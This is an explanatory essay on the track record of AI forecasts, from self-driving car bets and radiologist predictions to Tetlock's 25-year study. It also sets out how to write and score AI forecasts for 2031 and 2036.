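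### A bet on self-driving cars

In November 2010 the writer Ryan Avent argued that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed, and in *A Bet* (2010) he wagered $500 that on the daughter's 16th birthday, a person without a driver's license would not be able to get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there. The trip had to be legal, the car had to be on general sale or for hire, and nobody could help guide it, from inside or remotely.

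Lee won the bet when it came due in March 2026, as Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, but the result depended on the terms. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, now operates in 15 markets. It reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week earlier this year, up from 50,000 in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Avent would probably have won a bet on whether an unlicensed passenger could cross a large American city in a car with nobody at the wheel, although Waymo's use of remote staff might have led to a dispute. Lee had also doubted that consumers would get self-driving cars before the 2030s, which was too pessimistic.

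Lee gave four reasons in 2010: cars would struggle with fog, ice and other difficult conditions, products take much longer than prototypes, manufacturers would face huge lawsuits, and regulators would be timid. He expected regulators to delay the cars past 2026 even if everything else went well. The show notes for a discussion with Avent on *AI Summer*, Lee and Ball's podcast, describe Lee as right for the wrong reasons, because logistics and a long tail of rare situations had held Waymo back more than regulation had. That is a little harsh, since difficult conditions came first on his list.

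Car and technology executives were far more optimistic than Lee. The roboticist Rodney Brooks tracks 20 predictions they made around 2017. By January 2026, 18 had come due and none had come true (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*).

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, has been wrong most often in public. The first three rows below come from an investors' forum post, *Tesla Settles Another Fatality Case Out of Court*, and the last two come from Brooks.

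| Date of statement | What Musk said | Promised by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Tesla was "less than two years away from complete autonomy" | Mid-2018 | Tesla did not achieve it |
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | Tesla gave no such demonstration |
| March 2018 | Self-driving would probably be ready | End of 2019 | It was not |
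| October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | By November he was promising to double a fleet of 30 |
| 2025 | Robotaxis in six more cities | End of 2025 | None of the six had them |

In September 2026 Tesla began offering paid rides in Austin in a small fleet of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Some of its other robotaxis still carried a human safety monitor, according to The Standard's *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year* (2026).

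Even Waymo, the most successful robotaxi company, will probably miss its target. Its *2025 year in review* (2025) put it on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In September it was providing about 357,000 a week in California, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). To reach a million, it would need about 643,000 a week in its other states, nearly twice its California total.

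Another bet is still open. In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, the programmer Jeff Atwood wagers $10,000 against John Carmack that passengers in major cities will not be able to use level 5 cars by January 1, 2030. A level 5 car does all the driving in all conditions, apart from natural disasters and emergencies. Brooks notes that no company claims to have one.

### Radiologists and the 47%

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both dates have passed. AI can match radiologists at finding particular diseases in particular kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ and train them. The Mayo Clinic had about 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016.

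Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly, because he was thinking only of analyzing images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, carry out procedures, and discuss results with other doctors. An AI that reads images perfectly would still leave that work to people. If American hospitals had followed his advice and stopped training radiologists in 2016, they would have had no new ones from 2021 onward, because the training takes about five years after medical school.

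The most quoted number about AI and jobs comes from a 2013 paper by Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. They estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 70%. They and their colleagues judged by hand whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations, then trained an algorithm on those judgments and applied it to 702 occupations.

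Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of jobs were *potentially* automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. Critics often treat the 47% as a failed prediction of mass unemployment. A 2019 article that the research institute UNU-MERIT republished gives the timeframe as ten to 20 years and points out that US unemployment was at a historic low six years after the estimate. The two decades end in 2033. Even then, low unemployment wouldn't refute the estimate, because firms may keep people in jobs that a machine could do, and people who lose one job usually find another.

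The better objection is that Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations. In 2016, Melanie Arntz and two colleagues looked at the separate tasks that workers reported doing, and put only 9% of jobs in rich countries at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne's ratings also look odd in hindsight. They gave taxi drivers an 89% chance of being automatable and mathematicians about 5%.

The 2019 article has also held up poorly. It suggested that researchers might already have made the easiest gains in machine learning, and that driverless cars would stay off the roads for a long time.

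### Jobs and code

Leaders of AI laboratories tend to give shorter deadlines, so some of their deadlines have already passed. In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within a year. Those periods ended in September 2025 and March 2026. He was wrong on both dates if he meant all the world's software, but he may have been close, at least for some teams, if he meant his own company. In October 2026 Google still described AI's share of its production code only as "most".

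Amodei's error is small compared with those in the forecasts about cars. The change he expected within months is well under way, though it has taken perhaps a year or two longer. But even an accurate forecast about code would have been a poor guide to jobs, because programmers do much besides writing code.

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Programmers did start to use agents in 2025, but the effect on national productivity figures was small. Nobody can mark the forecast wrong, because he wrote "may". Amodei's warning of 10% to 20% unemployment runs until May 2030, so it is still open. Unemployment was still far below that range in May 2026, the earliest date he gave.

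### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought people expected far too much of AI and robots. On January 1, 2018, he published predictions with specific dates about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050.

Each prediction has one or more labels. "NET 2032" means the event will happen no earlier than 2032. "BY 2027" means it will happen by then. "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. As the dates pass, Brooks colors each one as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, and he never changes the original text.

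In January 2026 he concluded that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, though many readers in 2018 had thought him gloomy. For example, he had predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027, but in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%. He had hoped for a talking assistant that remembers long-term context by 2025, and judged that nobody had delivered one. He had predicted robots that help old people wash or get out of bed no earlier than 2028, but no robot has yet done even one such task reliably.

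Brooks's best prediction about AI was that the "next big thing" after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers about it. Large language models fit well, because ChatGPT took off in 2023 and the key paper behind it dates from 2017. Brooks admits that he had no idea what the next big thing would be.

His forecast for driverless taxis was clearly too pessimistic. He had said that a driverless service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would not reach any major US city before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco. He does not count it as a plain miss, because people help the cars remotely, and he has a separate category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that resemble what he predicted but fall short of what companies had promised. His objection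 has some merit. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked intersections. Still, passengers can hire a taxi with no driver in it, and most people who read his prediction in 2018 would say that it failed.

In mid-2026 Brooks graded his remaining predictions for the years before 2030 early, which left 19 open. Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* explains why he felt safe in ruling out driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He expected Waymo to go from five cities to ten in 2026, so it would have needed to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. But by December it was in 15 markets, three times as many as a year earlier, so it needs to grow only a little more than threefold, and one market can include several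 of the 100 cities. His prediction will probably turn out to be right, but he graded it too early.

A "no earlier than" prediction also suits a skeptic, because it can fail only if something happens early. Someone who had said "not before 2028" about every invention of the past decade would have an excellent record but would have told us very little. Brooks gives no probabilities, and he grades himself. Still, his scorecard shows that someone with long experience of robots could see in 2018 that the executives' dates were wrong.

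### Why the dates slipped

The most common mistake was to assume that a product was nearly ready because it performed well in a demonstration. Suppose a car makes one serious error every 1,000 miles. It has about an 87% chance of driving the 140 miles from Washington to Philadelphia without one, so a demonstration will usually go well. Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). If they made errors at that rate, they would make about 3,800 serious errors a week.

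At that scale, Waymo's fleet will meet a one-in-a-million-miles situation about four times a week, while an American who drives 13,500 miles a year will meet one about once in 75 years. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo's cars have driven into flooded streets, passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, and disrupted traffic during the Fourth of July fireworks. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 because the company had put more of them on the road, even though crashes per mile were falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

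On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in other states too. Lee had played down regulation only eight months earlier, but the ban suggests that his original argument deserved more credit. He wrote in 2010 that regulators would be timid because the public would blame them more for approving a self-driving car that killed someone than for the deaths that human drivers caused while such cars were kept off the road. By Waymo's count, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, though this is probably weak evidence about freeways, where its service began only in 2025. The company also says that nobody was hurt in the recent freeway incidents. But the regulator acted because the cars failed to recognize construction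 zones, which are part of the long tail of unusual driving situations.

Liability is harder to assess because a company that fears lawsuits will hold its cars back, which prevents the lawsuits. The closest thing to a test is Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and Cruise was not entirely open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the whole service that year, a much broader response than the same crash by a human driver would have brought, and closed the company in December 2024.

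Removing the driver was meant to save money, but companies still have to pay people for the other work drivers did. Waymo pays gig workers about $20 a time for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open, and it also needs remote staff, cleaners and people to plug in the cars. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. Like Hinton, executives who forecast cheap driverless taxis mistook the most visible task in a job for the whole job.

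### Capability and deployment

Forecasters who underestimated AI mostly misjudged its abilities on tests, while most of the forecasts since 2010 that overestimated it were about its use. There are several exceptions to this pattern, so we can't conclude that AI's abilities will always arrive sooner than people expect and its deployment later.

AI's founders overestimated what computers would soon be able to do. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. The first good candidate, a program's proof of the Robbins conjecture in algebra, came in 1996. Sixty years after Simon's prediction, almost everyone was too pessimistic about machines in mathematics. The early failure may have contributed to this pessimism. Muehlhauser describes how researchers in the 1970s learned to guard against overclaiming, and researchers who know their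 field was embarrassed before may set their dates too late. If so, the direction of the error depends partly on when people make their forecasts, and today's forecasters, who have watched AI beat expectations for several years, could easily overestimate it again.

More recent forecasts of AI's abilities have also been too high. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by about 2020. It still had not when Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their forecasts with events. A computer can score that game automatically, so AI does not always master easily checked tasks early, though few researchers were working on this one. Prieto mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Language models surprised most experts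 only later, in 2022 and 2023, as the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence points out.

Chatbots spread much faster than the rule would predict. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users about two months after its release. An argument in Lee's 2010 blog post explains this well. He wrote that consumer electronics had advanced quickly because their failures are mild. If a phone drops a call, "you just shrug". A chatbot's mistakes are usually mild too, and people could use it on devices they already owned. A robotaxi company, by contrast, has to buy every car, persuade regulators city by city, and avoid fatal crashes.

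That makes the harm a mistake would do a better guide to how fast AI will spread than a general rule about deployment, but only once the technology works. Badly folded laundry harms nobody, yet robots that fold it well are still not in people's homes. Once a product works, it can spread faster than skeptics expect, even if its mistakes are dangerous. Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold in about two years, so Brooks was too pessimistic about robotaxis, while the executives of 2017 were too optimistic.

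## Why is a ten-year forecast about AI hard to judge afterwards?

Lee and Avent could settle their bet after more than 15 years because they had agreed on the date, the two cities and the nap. Few ten-year forecasts about AI have terms that clear, and some that start out clear can no longer be graded by the time they come due.

### Words that can mean almost anything

According to a 1964 forecast, automation would advance from menial robots to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) asks whether a machine would qualify if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it could beat people at chess. Deep Blue had done the latter by 1997, so the forecast was right if chess counts but wrong on most other readings.

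Forecasts of "human-level" AI are also hard to judge. Even if the term means matching humans at most tasks, people can still argue about which tasks count and which humans set the standard, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out. AI's uneven abilities make judging harder. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, notes that a system better than people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

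"Transformative" is even harder to judge, because it requires a judgment about history. The Forecasting Research Institute will never score its Richter-scale question for much the same reason. A question can avoid this problem by naming a judge. One XPT question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. That is much easier to check, but it makes the forecast partly about Bostrom, who may apply a very strict standard or not comment at all.

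### Tests that don't last

A forecaster can avoid vague words by naming a benchmark, but AI benchmarks rarely stay useful for ten years. On MMLU, one of the tests in the XPT, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many leading models then clustered in the high 80s. Someone could still grade a forecast of the best MMLU score in 2030, but they would learn very little about AI that year from the result.

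A model's benchmark score may itself be unclear. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 could fill in a missing answer option on MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test during training. They also report that independent testers often get much lower scores than the companies do. If a forecasting question doesn't specify whose result counts, a forecast can be right according to the company's score but wrong according to an independent tester's.

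A forecast can also become impossible to judge because the test it depends on is no longer held. The Loebner Prize was a contest based on the Turing test, in which judges converse with people and programs and try to tell them apart. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* opened for forecasts in September 2021, and its five forecasters had a median of July 2031. But the contest had last taken place in 2019, according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous", so none of the forecasts were graded.

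A far more popular question has the same weakness. About 1,700 people have answered Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which sets four conditions. One requires the system to reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver medal. Nobody runs that contest any more, so someone will have to decide what counts as an equivalent test, including how long it lasts and how hard the judges try to identify the program.

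Sometimes the forecast event is clear enough, but nobody records whether it happened. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to organize a child's birthday party for some 20 guests by the end of the year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she says she asked two AI models in August to help grade her forecasts. One model's assessment was that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and the other's was that it probably hadn't. Cotra leaned toward the second view but left the result as unclear.

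Official statistics are more reliable, but they can fail too. Muehlhauser mentions a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

### Separating AI's effects from everything else

No statistical office can measure how fast productivity would have grown without AI, so people can agree on every published figure and still disagree about AI's effect. Suppose US output per hour grows by 2.4% a year from 2026 to 2036, one percentage point faster than the 1.4% average of the decade before 2025. An enthusiast could credit AI with the whole point, or with more, arguing that an aging workforce would otherwise have slowed growth. A skeptic could credit AI with Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points a year and attribute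 the rest to cheaper energy and better management.

For now, researchers can compare firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't, as they did in Denmark. By 2036 that method may no longer work, because almost every firm may be using AI.

Economists can get around this when they make forecasts by assuming different speeds of AI progress, as those in the study by Karger and colleagues did. But at most one of the three scenarios will come true, so nobody will be able to grade the forecasts for the other two, which contain most of what the economists believe about AI's effect on growth.

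### Forecasts that change what they predict

Gordon Moore later called Moore's law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip companies came to treat it as a schedule, because any company that missed it would fall behind its rivals. Sarma and colleagues think that AI forecasts can work similarly. Investors who expect powerful AI by 2030 pay for data centers, which make powerful AI by 2030 more likely. If it arrives by then, the forecast was correct, but it is hard to tell how much of that was because the forecaster understood AI and how much was because the forecast helped bring it about.

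A warning can help prevent the outcome it predicts. METR's chart of time horizons helped to start a campaign to slow AI down. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance of a catastrophe by 2036 if AI companies carry on as they are, but only a 10% chance if governments impose a pause, and thinks that publishing the warning gives a pause a 50% chance. The overall forecast is then 25%. If governments do impose a pause and no catastrophe follows, supporters will say that the pause worked and critics will say there was never any danger. A scoring rule can grade the 25% forecast, but not the 40% forecast for a world without a pause, which is the one people were arguing about.

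### Which forecast counts?

Forecasters who follow the evidence revise their numbers often, which is sensible but makes their record hard to judge. Metaculus's median date for a "weakly general" AI system was April 19, 2027 at one time and October 17, 2027 at another. Grading only the first forecast ignores everything the forecaster learned later, while grading only the last makes almost everyone look good, because by then the answer is nearly known. Suppose someone says every year from 2026 to 2036 that AGI is five years away. If it arrives in 2036, one of those 11 forecasts, made in 2031, will be exactly right, and people may well quote that one.

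Definitions can change too. The Metaculus question was once titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Someone who remembers that title could take a "yes" as the arrival of AGI, while someone who has seen only the current title would see a lesser milestone.

Cotra acknowledges making a similar change. In January she forecast when a leading AI company could fire all of its human technical staff and slow down by no more than 25%. By August she was forecasting "parity", the point at which the company would be better off losing those people than its AI agents. She expects the two to come at about the same time, but they might not. If a company would keep 60% of its pace without the people and 50% without the agents, it has reached parity, but firing the people would slow it by 40%, which is over the 25% limit.

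People also reinterpret forecasts once they know what happened. Cotra had given AI about a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper alone. She called the outcome ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. That reading seems fair, and it counts against her own forecast. A less scrupulous forecaster could reinterpret a wrong forecast to make it look right, and this isn't always easy to distinguish from an honest clarification. Hinton, for example, explained that his remark about radiologists had been only about analyzing images, which may simply be what he meant.

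People also tend to remember the forecasters who got lucky. If 1,000 people each pick a random year between 2027 and 2076 for the arrival of AGI, and it arrives in that period, about 20 of them will have named the exact year, and those 20 will be the ones interviewed. A few selected examples don't show how often long-range forecasts come true, yet Muehlhauser observes that people who believe in such forecasting usually list a few old predictions that look prescient, while people who don't believe in it list a few that failed badly.

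### Looking for a long-range track record

Open Philanthropy makes grants partly on the basis of long-range forecasts, so Muehlhauser looked for better evidence than anecdotes in past forecasting exercises that looked at least ten years ahead. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much from them.

Vague wording and missing data were only part of the reason past forecasts were hard to judge. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so nobody could check their calibration. There was usually no baseline forecast for comparison, so a list of easy predictions could look impressive. Apparently, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises had gone back to check the results, so forecasters probably had little reason to be careful. Even where one method did better than another, the studies weren't designed to show why. It was also unclear how far any of this applied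 to Open Philanthropy's own forecasts.

Some old forecasts are precise enough to grade. One from 1972 put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and one from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The actual figures were about 370 and 6.1 billion, so both forecasts were within 5%. But both quantities had been growing fairly smoothly for decades. In a reply to *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a reader objects to treating feasibility as a yes-or-no question, since long-range forecasting is trivially possible for some things and trivially impossible for others.

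### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

The best evidence on long-range forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who in 1988 and 1997 asked small groups of people for forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these came due in 2022, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

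The 13 participants in 1988 and the 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test. Those in 1997 also estimated the chances of 40 border changes and secessions. The researchers counted people as experts on a subject if it was a large part of their professional work. By that standard, 15 were experts on nuclear weapons and nine on borders.

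Tetlock and colleagues graded each forecast with the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the probability the person gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. They compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that always gives the true frequency of change over the period. The second rule has an unfair advantage because nobody could have known that frequency at the time.

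| Subject and horizon | Cases that changed | "No change" rule | True-frequency rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
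| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 10 and 25 years, the nuclear experts beat both rules by a wide margin. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to the candidates that didn't. The non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, the experts had no advantage, and everyone's errors grew about 2.5 times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons. The border forecasters' error was about a third lower than that of the true-frequency rule at ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25 years.

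These results are more encouraging than many skeptics expected, but they rest on very little evidence. All the nuclear cases that changed came from three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea). The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and their scale had no option between 0% and 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues had also chosen slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and they attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

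### How much of this applies to AI?

In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues discuss the political scientist Daniel Treisman's suggestion about why expertise helped in forecasting nuclear proliferation but not border changes. Experts should have the greatest advantage where causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. A country needs certain materials and skills to build a bomb, and a government that thinks the bomb is worth the sanctions, whereas borders change for many different local reasons.

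Parts of AI resemble the nuclear case. Companies need chips and electricity in fairly predictable amounts, and both take years to supply. Someone who knows those industries well might forecast the computing power available in 2036 better than a simple rule would. Laws, professions and hospital staffing also change slowly, so the evidence probably applies to some forecasts of AI's impact.

Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects in which less than a quarter of the cases would change over 25 years, so a forecast of "no change" was hard to beat. It is much easier to beat when forecasting AI capability. For AI's time horizon, "no change" would be clearly wrong after one year. Tetlock and colleagues also expect accuracy to fall faster when the rate of change itself changes. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI breakthrough a 2% chance each year, or 18% over ten years. If progress speeds up after five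 years and the yearly chance rises to 10%, the true ten-year figure is 47%. The forecaster could be perfectly calibrated for the first five years and still be far too low over ten.

The study shows that informed people can forecast ten years ahead better than simple rules can when conditions are favorable, but the conditions for forecasting AI's capabilities look close to the opposite.

### Does a good short-run record help?

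People have to decide whose forecasts for 2036 to believe before that year arrives, so it is natural to look at who has been right over the past two or three years. Tetlock's results offer some support for this, since the nuclear experts were ahead at five years and still ahead at 25. However, they were forecasting the same thing each time, and its causes changed little.

A short track record may not show which long-term forecasts about AI are right, because steady exponential growth and growth that is about to level off can look almost identical for a year or two. A forecaster could therefore be right about everything up to 2028 and badly wrong by 2036 with the same view of AI. A bad short-term record is probably more useful, since someone whose 90% predictions come true only half the time is unlikely to become well calibrated over longer periods.

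The XPT provides the only direct evidence on AI, and it is easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions that had answers with their beliefs about risks to humanity by 2100, including the risk from AI. All of the correlations were close to zero, meaning there was almost no straight-line relationship between accuracy and these beliefs, and none was statistically significant.

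The institute found that forecasters who were accurate in the short run disagree with one another about the long run, and that as a group they are neither more nor less worried than inaccurate ones. This doesn't mean that forecasting skill is useless over the long run. The institute could compare short-run accuracy only with long-run beliefs, not with long-run accuracy, because nobody knows yet what will happen by 2100.

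Skill could matter a great deal even if it is uncorrelated with how high forecasters put a risk. Suppose four accurate forecasters put some risk at 4%, 5%, 5% and 6%, and four inaccurate ones put it at 1%, 2%, 8% and 9%. Both groups average 5%, so accuracy and belief are uncorrelated. But if the true risk is 5%, every accurate forecaster is within one percentage point of it, while every inaccurate one is off by at least three. The XPT's measure of skill is also rough, because only four of the 38 questions were about tests of AI.

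Experts and superforecasters also gave similar answers to many of the short-run questions while disagreeing strongly about the long-run risks, as Avital Morris notes in a post written with the institute. If both sides expect the same thing by 2030, seeing it happen can't show which side is right about 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most convinced of AI's dangers made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views once the risk of an embarrassing result is far enough away. A more charitable explanation is that someone who expects AI progress to accelerate would also expect the first few years to look fairly ordinary. Both explanations could be partly true.

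More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including ones on the share of adults in the labor force in rich countries and the date of the first publicly known advanced AI. The institute can then check whether the people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over five to eight. That would be a much better test of whether skill lasts, but it still wouldn't test forecasts for 2100. The institute has also brought together 22 people who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which one group put at 20% and the other at 0.12%. Their task was to look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most.

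Some possible 2030 results would be much stronger evidence than others about whose view of AI is right. On the question about Bostrom, experts gave a 9% chance that he will affirm that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. Someone who now thinks the two groups equally likely to have the right view should become 90% confident in the experts' view if Bostrom does affirm it, because the experts gave that result nine times the probability. If he doesn't, that person's confidence in the experts should fall only from 50% to 48%. Both groups thought this second result far more likely, and it would leave their disagreement almost as unresolved as it was in 2022.

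## How can a prediction about AI in 2031 or 2036 be written and scored?

Someone who thinks AI is underhyped can turn that belief into forecasts that others can grade. Most of the work comes at the start, when the forecaster decides what to measure, who will measure it and when, and what happens if nobody does.

### Six questions

A fair set of questions has to cover capability, adoption, output and jobs. Sarma and colleagues note that AI could advance quickly inside laboratories with little visible effect on the economy, or improve modestly but spread fast and change the economy a great deal. Questions about benchmarks alone or growth alone would miss one of these cases.

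| | Quantity | Source | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Highest Epoch Capabilities Index score of any model the public can use, on the scale where GPT-5 scores 150 | Epoch AI | A named statistician fits Epoch AI's formula to public benchmark scores |
| Adoption by firms | Share of US businesses that use AI | Census Bureau business survey | The bureau's closest replacement, then the largest private survey with a random sample |
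| Use at work | Share of US work hours that generative AI assists | The survey estimates that LEAP used | Three named judges choose the closest survey |
| Output | Average yearly growth in US output per hour worked, starting from 2026 | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Real GDP divided by total hours worked |
| Participation | Share of US adults working or looking for work, average for the year | Bureau of Labor Statistics | The same share from the Census Bureau's largest household survey |
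| Unemployment | US unemployment rate, average for the year | Bureau of Labor Statistics | As for participation |

The capability question covers only models the public can use, because outsiders can't test the ones that companies keep to themselves. It specifies a scale because Epoch AI has changed its scale once. METR's time horizon would be easier to interpret, but METR may run out of long enough tasks well before 2036.

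Written out in full, the output question for 2031 might read:

> At what average annual rate will output per hour in the US nonfarm business sector grow from 2026 to 2031? The answer will come from the figures on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' website on June 30, 2032. If the bureau no longer publishes them, the rate will be calculated from real GDP divided by total hours worked. If that is also impossible, the three judges named below will choose the closest official figure. If two of them think nothing is close enough, the question is void.

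The date in 2032 gives the bureau time to revise its first estimates. *ForecastBench* (2024), which tests AI forecasters on questions that run from seven days to ten years, also uses the latest version of the data. Revisions can be large. The 2% estimate of AI-assisted work hours that Murphy and colleagues showed LEAP's panel later became a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. If researchers can't measure today's figure more precisely, the survey's imprecision could make a correct forecast for 2031 look wrong. This is therefore the weakest of the six questions.

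Some questions fail however carefully people write them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system in which AI models wrote and settled 1,499 forecasting questions. An expert forecaster checked a random sample of 100 and decided that three should be void. The system had caught only one of those three. Questions about 2036 will probably fail more often, because more can change in ten years, so it is worth adding a sentence that sets out a fallback.

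The next table gives an imaginary person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

| | Latest figure | Forecast for 2031 | Forecast for 2036 | Baseline for 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 174 | 215 / 240 / 285 | 230 / 290 / 400 | 244 |
| Adoption by firms | About 25% | 35% / 55% / 80% | 45% / 72% / 95% | 56% |
| Use at work | 4.1% (2024) | 9% / 20% / 42% | 12% / 35% / 70% | 4.1% |
| Output | 1.4% a year (decade before 2025) | 0.9% / 2.0% / 3.8% | 0.9% / 2.2% / 5.0% | 1.4% |
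| Participation | 62.6% (2025) | 59.0% / 61.3% / 62.6% | 55.0% / 60.2% / 62.5% | 62.6% |
| Unemployment | About 4% | 3.4% / 4.7% / 8% | 3.3% / 5% / 13% | 4% |

The baselines extend the recent trend for the first two questions and assume no change for the rest. Past values are a useful check on the outer percentiles. According to Karger and colleagues, participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, so this forecaster's 10th percentile for 2031 would be the lowest rate in about 60 years.

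To test whether a group expects too little of AI, the organizers have every member fill in the same table and use the median answer to each question.

### Scoring a probability

Some forecasts give the chance of an event. The Brier score, which Tetlock and colleagues used for their 25-year forecasts, is the squared error of the probability, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, so higher is better.

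In the XPT of 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts gave it 8.6%.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Someone who said 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95 | (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic score | ln 0.023 ≈ −3.77 | ln 0.086 ≈ −2.45 | −0.69 |

The two groups' Brier scores were almost equally bad. Their logarithmic scores differ more, because the experts' probability was 3.7 times the superforecasters'. Logarithmic scores are also easy to combine, since adding them is the same as multiplying the probabilities. On the XPT's four questions about AI tests, the experts' logarithmic scores totaled −6.2 and the superforecasters' −10.4.

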